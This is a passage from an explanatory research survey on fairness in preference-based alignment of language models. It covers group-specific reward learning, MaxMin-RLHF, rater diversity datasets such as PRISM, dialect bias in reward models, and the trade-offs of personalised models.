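This example works because the answers people compared are very different from the ones the starting model gives. In the standard procedure, the starting model writes the answers that people compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers occur as often as they do in the starting model's output. Their exponential result is therefore more worrying for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

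A model can have low distortion and still be unfair. In the 60/40 example, always giving A produces the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1, the best possible value, but 40% of people get nothing. Nash learning would also always choose A if the model were free to move from its starting point. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses distortion for separate groups.

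### Learning a reward for each group

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which party each comparison came from. In their example, half of the population gets 1, ½ and 0 from answers A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every answer wins half of them, so a single reward model cannot show that B is a compromise. With a separate reward for each party, a developer who maximises Nash welfare or the smallest return will choose B. B is the only best choice if the model must give a fixed answer to each prompt, but choosing A or C at random with equal probability would also give each party ½ on average.

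Their method first estimates all the parties' rewards together, on the assumption that the same few underlying factors explain everyone's preferences. It then puts a margin of error around each estimate. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards within those margins, which avoids relying on answers that the data barely cover. With n comparisons from each of M parties, d features and r shared factors, the loss of Nash welfare is at most on the order of

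C* √[(r² + d r² ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n]

where C* is larger when the data cover the best policy poorly, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 4,096 features, 100 parties and two shared factors. The terms in the inner brackets add up to about 1,400, whereas learning each reward separately would replace them with about 4,096. With five factors the terms add up to more than 8,500, so sharing no longer improves the guarantee.

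Welfare functions also need information that comparisons do not provide. Suppose one answer gives two parties rewards of (1, 0.2) and another gives them (0.5, 0.5). The Nash products are 0.2 and 0.25, so the second answer is better. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, but the products become 2.4 and 2.25, so the first answer is now better. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant added to the rewards in advance and acknowledge that a different value could lead to a different policy.

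### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do not need to know in advance who belongs to which group, but they do choose the number of groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
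3. Find the group that gets the lowest reward from the current language model.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, and return to step 3.

They also compare a model trained on a single reward with a model trained for one group alone, and prove a lower bound on how much worse the single-reward model serves that group. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

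In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the test does not show what happens when one group can gain only if the other loses.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating users who had opposing preferences. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance (50%). MaxMin-RLHF sorted every user into the right group after four rounds.

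The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The second group is the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

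MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points compared with the 10:1 model. But it appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so part of this gain may come from more data on the minority. The second group's win rate was only 2 to 8 points higher than with a single reward model trained on equal groups. Each test used 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for each win rate.

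The method also compares scores from separately trained reward models to decide which group is worst off. Each group's preference comparisons determine only the differences between that group's own scores, so the developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale. If one group's scores were all 10 points too low, that group would look worst off at almost every step.

### Other ways to protect groups

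Group-robust optimisation, as in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), applies a similar idea to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. The general approach is to measure how badly the language model predicts each group's choices and reduce the largest of these errors. In the 60/40 example, let z = τ ln(π(A)/π(B)). The DPO loss is −ln σ(z) for people who prefer A and −ln σ(−z) for people who prefer B. Minimising the average loss over everyone gives z = 0.405, so the model chooses A 98% of the time, as before. Minimising the larger of the two losses gives z = 0, so it chooses A 50% of the time.

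However, a group's choices can be hard to predict even when the model serves it well. Suppose 90% of people always prefer A and the other 10% choose at random because they don't care. The second group's choices are always harder to predict, and its loss is smallest when the model predicts that A and B are equally likely to be chosen (z = 0). Minimizing only the largest group loss would therefore make the model give B half the time, although nobody prefers B.

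In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) propose PA-RLHF, which sorts raters into clusters and trains a reward model for each cluster. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. A third of the raters wanted short answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones.

| Group, as the paper labels it | Accuracy, single reward model | Accuracy, PA-RLHF |
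|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and the group that had been best served became the worst served. Each group had 20 raters, so the labels "majority" and "minority" are misleading. The experiment shows that a single reward model can fit conflicting preferences badly, but not that a majority outvoted a minority. The single model is also a weak baseline, because its overall accuracy was slightly below chance.

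Gopinadh and colleagues trained only the reward models, not a language model. Separate reward models are enough if each user can have a chatbot suited to their own group. If everyone shares one chatbot, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the rewards.

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build the welfare function into the feedback. A teacher compares runs by their welfare, and the program learns a separate reward for each objective from these comparisons. They report that the method balanced efficiency and equity well even when the teachers were short-sighted or made mistakes. However, the teachers were synthetic, and the objectives it balances need not represent people.

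### Progress since the 2024 survey

Reuel and Ma asked for tests of MaxMin-RLHF on real people's preferences and for other welfare objectives. They also wanted practical tests of Zhong and colleagues' method and an online version that collects new feedback as it learns.

Theory now covers more welfare objectives. The current version of Zhong and colleagues' paper gives guarantees for the sum, the minimum and the Nash product of people's utilities. It also covers cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single reward can represent. The method still learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand.

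Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study online learning from several sources of feedback. Over K rounds with M sources, their algorithm's regret is at most about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ω is the most that each source's choice probabilities can differ, in total, from those of a single ideal judge. With 10,000 rounds and 25 sources, the first term is only 20. But if 40% of the sources always prefer B and the ideal judge prefers A, ω grows with every round and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The algorithm treats disagreement as error, so it does not provide the fair online learning that Reuel and Ma wanted.

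Evidence from real disagreements is even weaker. Chakraborty, Gopinadh, Siddique and their colleagues all used simulated preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues used real raters, but the disagreement they set out to detect came from the raters being given different instructions. Simulated groups are easier to serve fairly because each has a consistent goal and everyone belongs to exactly one group.

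### Who gains control under max-min

In the 60/40 example, the max-min rule ignores the sizes of the groups. If 99% of people preferred A and 1% preferred B, it would still give each answer half the time. A group that is hard to please can gain even more. Suppose A is worth 1 to the 99% and 0 to the 1%, while B is worth 0 to the 99% and 0.1 to the 1%. The max-min rule gives A only about 9% of the time, because both groups then get about 0.09. Always giving A would raise the average to 0.99.

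Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the related concern that average utility can also favour a small group if its preferences are extreme enough. Proportional representation avoids both problems in this example because it gives A 99% of the time, however strongly the 1% feel. But it would also give the low-income students little weight if they were only 1% of users, even though the information about grants matters greatly to them and is almost no burden to the others.

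A developer could exclude preferences that it considers harmful before applying any rule. Zhong and colleagues' method does not cover this decision or the choice of parties and their weights. The case for max-min is strongest when the groups have legitimate claims, their benefits are on similar scales, and a compromise takes little from the majority.

The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. With equally weighted groups, maximizing Nash welfare selects A half the time in the 60/40 example. If the developer splits A's supporters into two groups, A is selected two thirds of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed. Max-min would still select A half the time, because a duplicate group does not change the minimum. However, splitting people into groups with different preferences can change the max-min result, since a new group may become the worst off.

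Clustering can miss the groups that matter. MaxMin-RLHF identified its groups perfectly when there were two simulated groups with opposing preferences. PA-RLHF's clusters matched the true groups much less well, scoring 0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Clusters also depend on how people answered the prompts they saw. If low-income students agree with everyone else on most questions, a clustering method may put them in the majority's group, and the reward model will again average away their interest in grants.

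## Who gives the feedback and whom the trained model serves

A rule for combining preferences can use only those a developer has collected. Reuel and Ma also ask who gives the feedback and whether the finished model is fair. Since their survey, researchers have gathered feedback from much wider groups and measured bias in dozens of reward models, but far fewer have tested whether that bias gives any group of users worse answers.

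### Who the raters are

Developers publish little about the people who rate answers, according to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). One exception is HH, an open dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH's 169,352 comparisons came from only 115 people. That averages about 1,470 each, so one person's taste can have a noticeable effect. The dataset does not link comparisons to individual raters, so nobody outside Anthropic can measure that effect.

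The instructions given to raters also affect what the model learns. Companies often define a good answer narrowly and ask raters to apply that definition. If the guidelines call for a formal tone, even a diverse group of raters will teach the model to be formal.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and gave raters no definition of a good answer. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who filled in a survey about their backgrounds and values and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, saw up to four models' answers to their opening message and rated each from "terrible" to "perfect". The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone spoke English, and the full group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

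Participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86–89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Model preferences also differed by region: compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people varied considerably.

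Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew a small group, picked the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less. In the American sample, compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white. The groups only chose among finished models, so the experiment does not show how much raters would change a model during training.

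### Answers that raters never see

Even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to cover both ends and the middle of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression.

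Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, so a religious rater would usually have had no religious answer to choose.

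A simple remedy is to ask one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the figure rose from 15% to 60%. They also trained models on preferences for each type of value, using GPT-4o as the rater. Models trained on the varied answers beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, while those trained on separately written answers won only about half the time, which is close to chance. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the test shows that models can learn these preferences from varied answers, but not that people would like the results.

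Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. In PRISM, each prompt has only one rater.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model can inherit values from it as well as learn them from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built from Llama and those built from Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for the source and quantity of preference data.

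### Three different failures

Discussions of bias in RLHF often run together three problems:

- The reward model is less accurate for some users, so it more often ranks a worse answer above a better one.
- The reward model gives lower scores to text in some users' language.
- The trained model gives some users worse answers.

Lower scores do not always lead to worse answers, because training depends on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose a model can give a good or a poor answer, starts out giving each half the time, and trains with the penalty τ set to 1.

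| Language of the prompt | Score of good answer | Score of poor answer | Trained model gives good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Dialect, with both scores lower | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Dialect, with the wrong ranking | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Penalizing an answer for its dialect teaches the model to avoid writing in that dialect, whereas lowering both scores by the same amount has no effect.

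### What tests of reward models have found

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared eight reward models' scores for different groups of people, in this case researchers in eight academic fields, including physics and economics. For each field, they had the models score 2,000 expert-written abstracts, each as the answer to a request for an abstract with its title. They assumed that the abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model would give every field the same average score. But for every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

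These gaps are between different prompts, so they may not affect training. Academic fields are also a poor substitute for groups such as women or speakers of a dialect. Song and colleagues report that the best reward models were also the fairest, but they measured fairness by dividing the largest gap by the average score. That percentage, like Jain's index, depends on where the scale starts, and reward scores have no natural zero. The top-ranked reward model had the second-largest differences of the eight when measured by a statistic that does not depend on the zero point.

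Dialect provides a better test because researchers can change the language and keep the meaning. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to translate them into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested gave the better answer the higher score less often after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one example, a reward model ranked a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but reversed that ranking when the request was in dialect.

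All 17 models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally large). But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translation software may have produced awkward text that the reward models scored lower for reasons other than dialect. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the output of one of the two translation tools as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were not answers to prompts.

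When the prompt was in dialect, every reward model still preferred an answer in standard English. This preference may not be harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They recommend involving speakers in deciding which a model should use.

Newer reward models have smaller and less consistent biases. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten of them by pairing the same correct answer with a question written in standard English and in African American English. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction depended on the subject. On average, they favoured standard English for questions about algorithms and the dialect for questions about logic and planning. The effect sizes were at most 0.25. This test changes the question and not the answer,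 so it measures the kind of gap that does not necessarily affect training.

Other tests compare reward models' opinions with people's. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven older reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of people. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ordering the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view did not remove the bias.

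This method can make an evenly divided group look well represented even if the reward model does not reflect its members' opinions. When the model gives every option nearly the same score, the resulting percentages are nearly equal and so resemble the group's answers.

### Whether biased rewards produce worse answers

Language models give worse answers in some dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rephrased in non-standard English. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7–20 points for Singaporean and African American English on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These larger figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in the other dialect. A model that got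 80 of 100 questions right in each dialect, but not the same 80, would still show a drop.

In 2026, Elle found that every model family she tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less well in African American English. In nine smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Awkward or unfamiliar spelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

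But this does not show that reward models cause the gap. Elle found that models were already worse at predicting text in African American English before RLHF, giving each word or part of a word about 43% less probability on average than in the standard version. At least part of the problem therefore exists before anyone rates an answer. Elle did not train any models, so her results cannot show how much each stage contributes.

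*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the one in reward models. Given a passage in the dialect, all six models tested assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English. When they had to choose between continuations, most again favoured standard English, but Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63% of the time. The other models could have learned this preference from reward models or from training text that contained too little of the dialect.

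Direct evidence requires training a model on a biased reward. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models* (Song, 2025) did this with Phi-1.5, a small language model, and found that bias in the reward model can pass into the trained model. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a similar effect in image generation. Race and gender predicted the scores that reward models gave to pictures of people, and using those reward models to optimise images changed the mix of people shown. Neither study measured how well a chatbot answers different groups of users. To test that, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a reward model that is equally accurate in both dialects and one with a reward model that is less accurate in one of them, then compare their answers to the same questions in each dialect.

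### Imposing parity during training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness condition to the training of the reward model. For each comparison, the reward model gives a probability that the rater would choose the answer they did choose. Let qᵢ be the average of this probability over comparisons from group i. The method requires

|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ

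for every pair of groups, and a penalty grows during training until the condition holds. Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity, but it is closer to equal accuracy, so it addresses the first of the three failures. They also offer versions based on equalised odds and counterfactual fairness.

When groups want opposite things, as in the 60/40 example, exact parity requires the reward model to give A and B the same score, so its predictions are no better than a coin toss for either group. Minimising the largest group loss has the same effect here.

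Choi and colleagues present a theorem that fairness carries over from the reward to the trained model. The model's unfairness will be at most that of a model trained without the fairness condition, plus a small error, so the theorem does not guarantee a fair model if ordinary training produces a very unfair one. Another of their upper limits on the trained model's unfairness is the starting model's unfairness plus √(2K), where K is the KL divergence between the two models. In the earlier example where a 60/40 split became 98/2, K is about 0.6 and the limit exceeds 1. It therefore rules nothing out, because a gap between two probabilities is never more than 1.

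They trained reward models on PRISM, using three small language models, and tested them on questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two people committed a crime when the text does not say. With the parity condition, a bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B and by about a fifth for the other two models, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, the comparison was with the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than the condition. The reward models also only chose among existing answers. The tests measured stereotypes about the people in a question and did not compare the quality of answers for different users.

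### Feedback without human raters

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers two extensions of RLHF that reduce the need for human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the answers, often by following written principles. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running code or comparing a number with the solution.

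With AI feedback, the writers of the principles gain influence that raters used to have. The model that applies the principles also matters. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with human labels in 86% of comparisons on the traditional–secular scale and 78% on the security–self-expression scale. If a judge makes more mistakes on text in one dialect, well-written principles will not prevent unfairness. A developer can test for this as Mire and colleagues did, by translating the comparisons and measuring the judge's accuracy again.

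An automatic check rewards a correct answer equally whoever asked the question, but the trained model may still answer correctly less often for some users. Elle's accuracy tests used questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, and models still did worse in African American English. If all the training problems are in standard English, an accurate check will not reveal this gap. Developers could include the same problems in several dialects and compare success rates. Automatic checks also cannot settle questions of taste or values, for which developers still need people's preferences or written principles.

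### Public input on the principles

In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, which Kirk and colleagues cite, used public input to align a language model. PRISM also asked each participant to write instructions for how a model should behave. Common themes in these instructions were factuality, professionalism, harmlessness and a human manner.

People agree on such themes more easily than on what they require. Two people who both want a harmless model may disagree about whether it should give an opinion on abortion. The qualities that PRISM participants called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with the qualities they later gave as reasons for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the design of the task may partly explain this, and note that people might reach different conclusions if they discussed the principles as a group. An organisation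 that consults the public should therefore show people answers produced under the proposed principles and let them revise the wording.

### One model, personal models or a range of views

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one.

A single shared model would treat both kinds of user alike. It is easier to test than thousands of personal versions, and nobody gets different information because a program has guessed their background. The main objection is that no single model suits most people. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when compared with at most three others.

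A personalised model could learn that a user is religious and answer accordingly, so members of a minority could get answers that suit them without outvoting the majority. Community Alignment is more useful than PRISM for developing such models because it has a median of 26 conversations per person, compared with six. But Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or those of others. For example, some participants wanted chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can be harmful. Personalisation also has a cold start problem, because the model has no data on a new user. If it infers the user's values from their dialect, it may stereotype them.

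A model that represents a range of views could offer a grieving person both religious and secular comfort, or ask which they would prefer. It would not need a profile of the user, and people would see views other than their own. But a grieving person may not want several perspectives, and presenting a range of views on factual questions can give errors undeserved weight. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but this does not show that they preferred balanced answers. Someone who chose a traditional answer half the time and a secular one the other half would get the same average as someone who always chose the balanced one.

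Whether a model should adapt to its user depends on whom the answer affects. Personalisation makes sense for the tone of a condolence message, which matters mainly to the person reading it. If a manager asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, the applicants also have a stake, and adapting to the manager's preferences could reproduce the manager's prejudices. That task needs shared rules that the manager cannot switch off.
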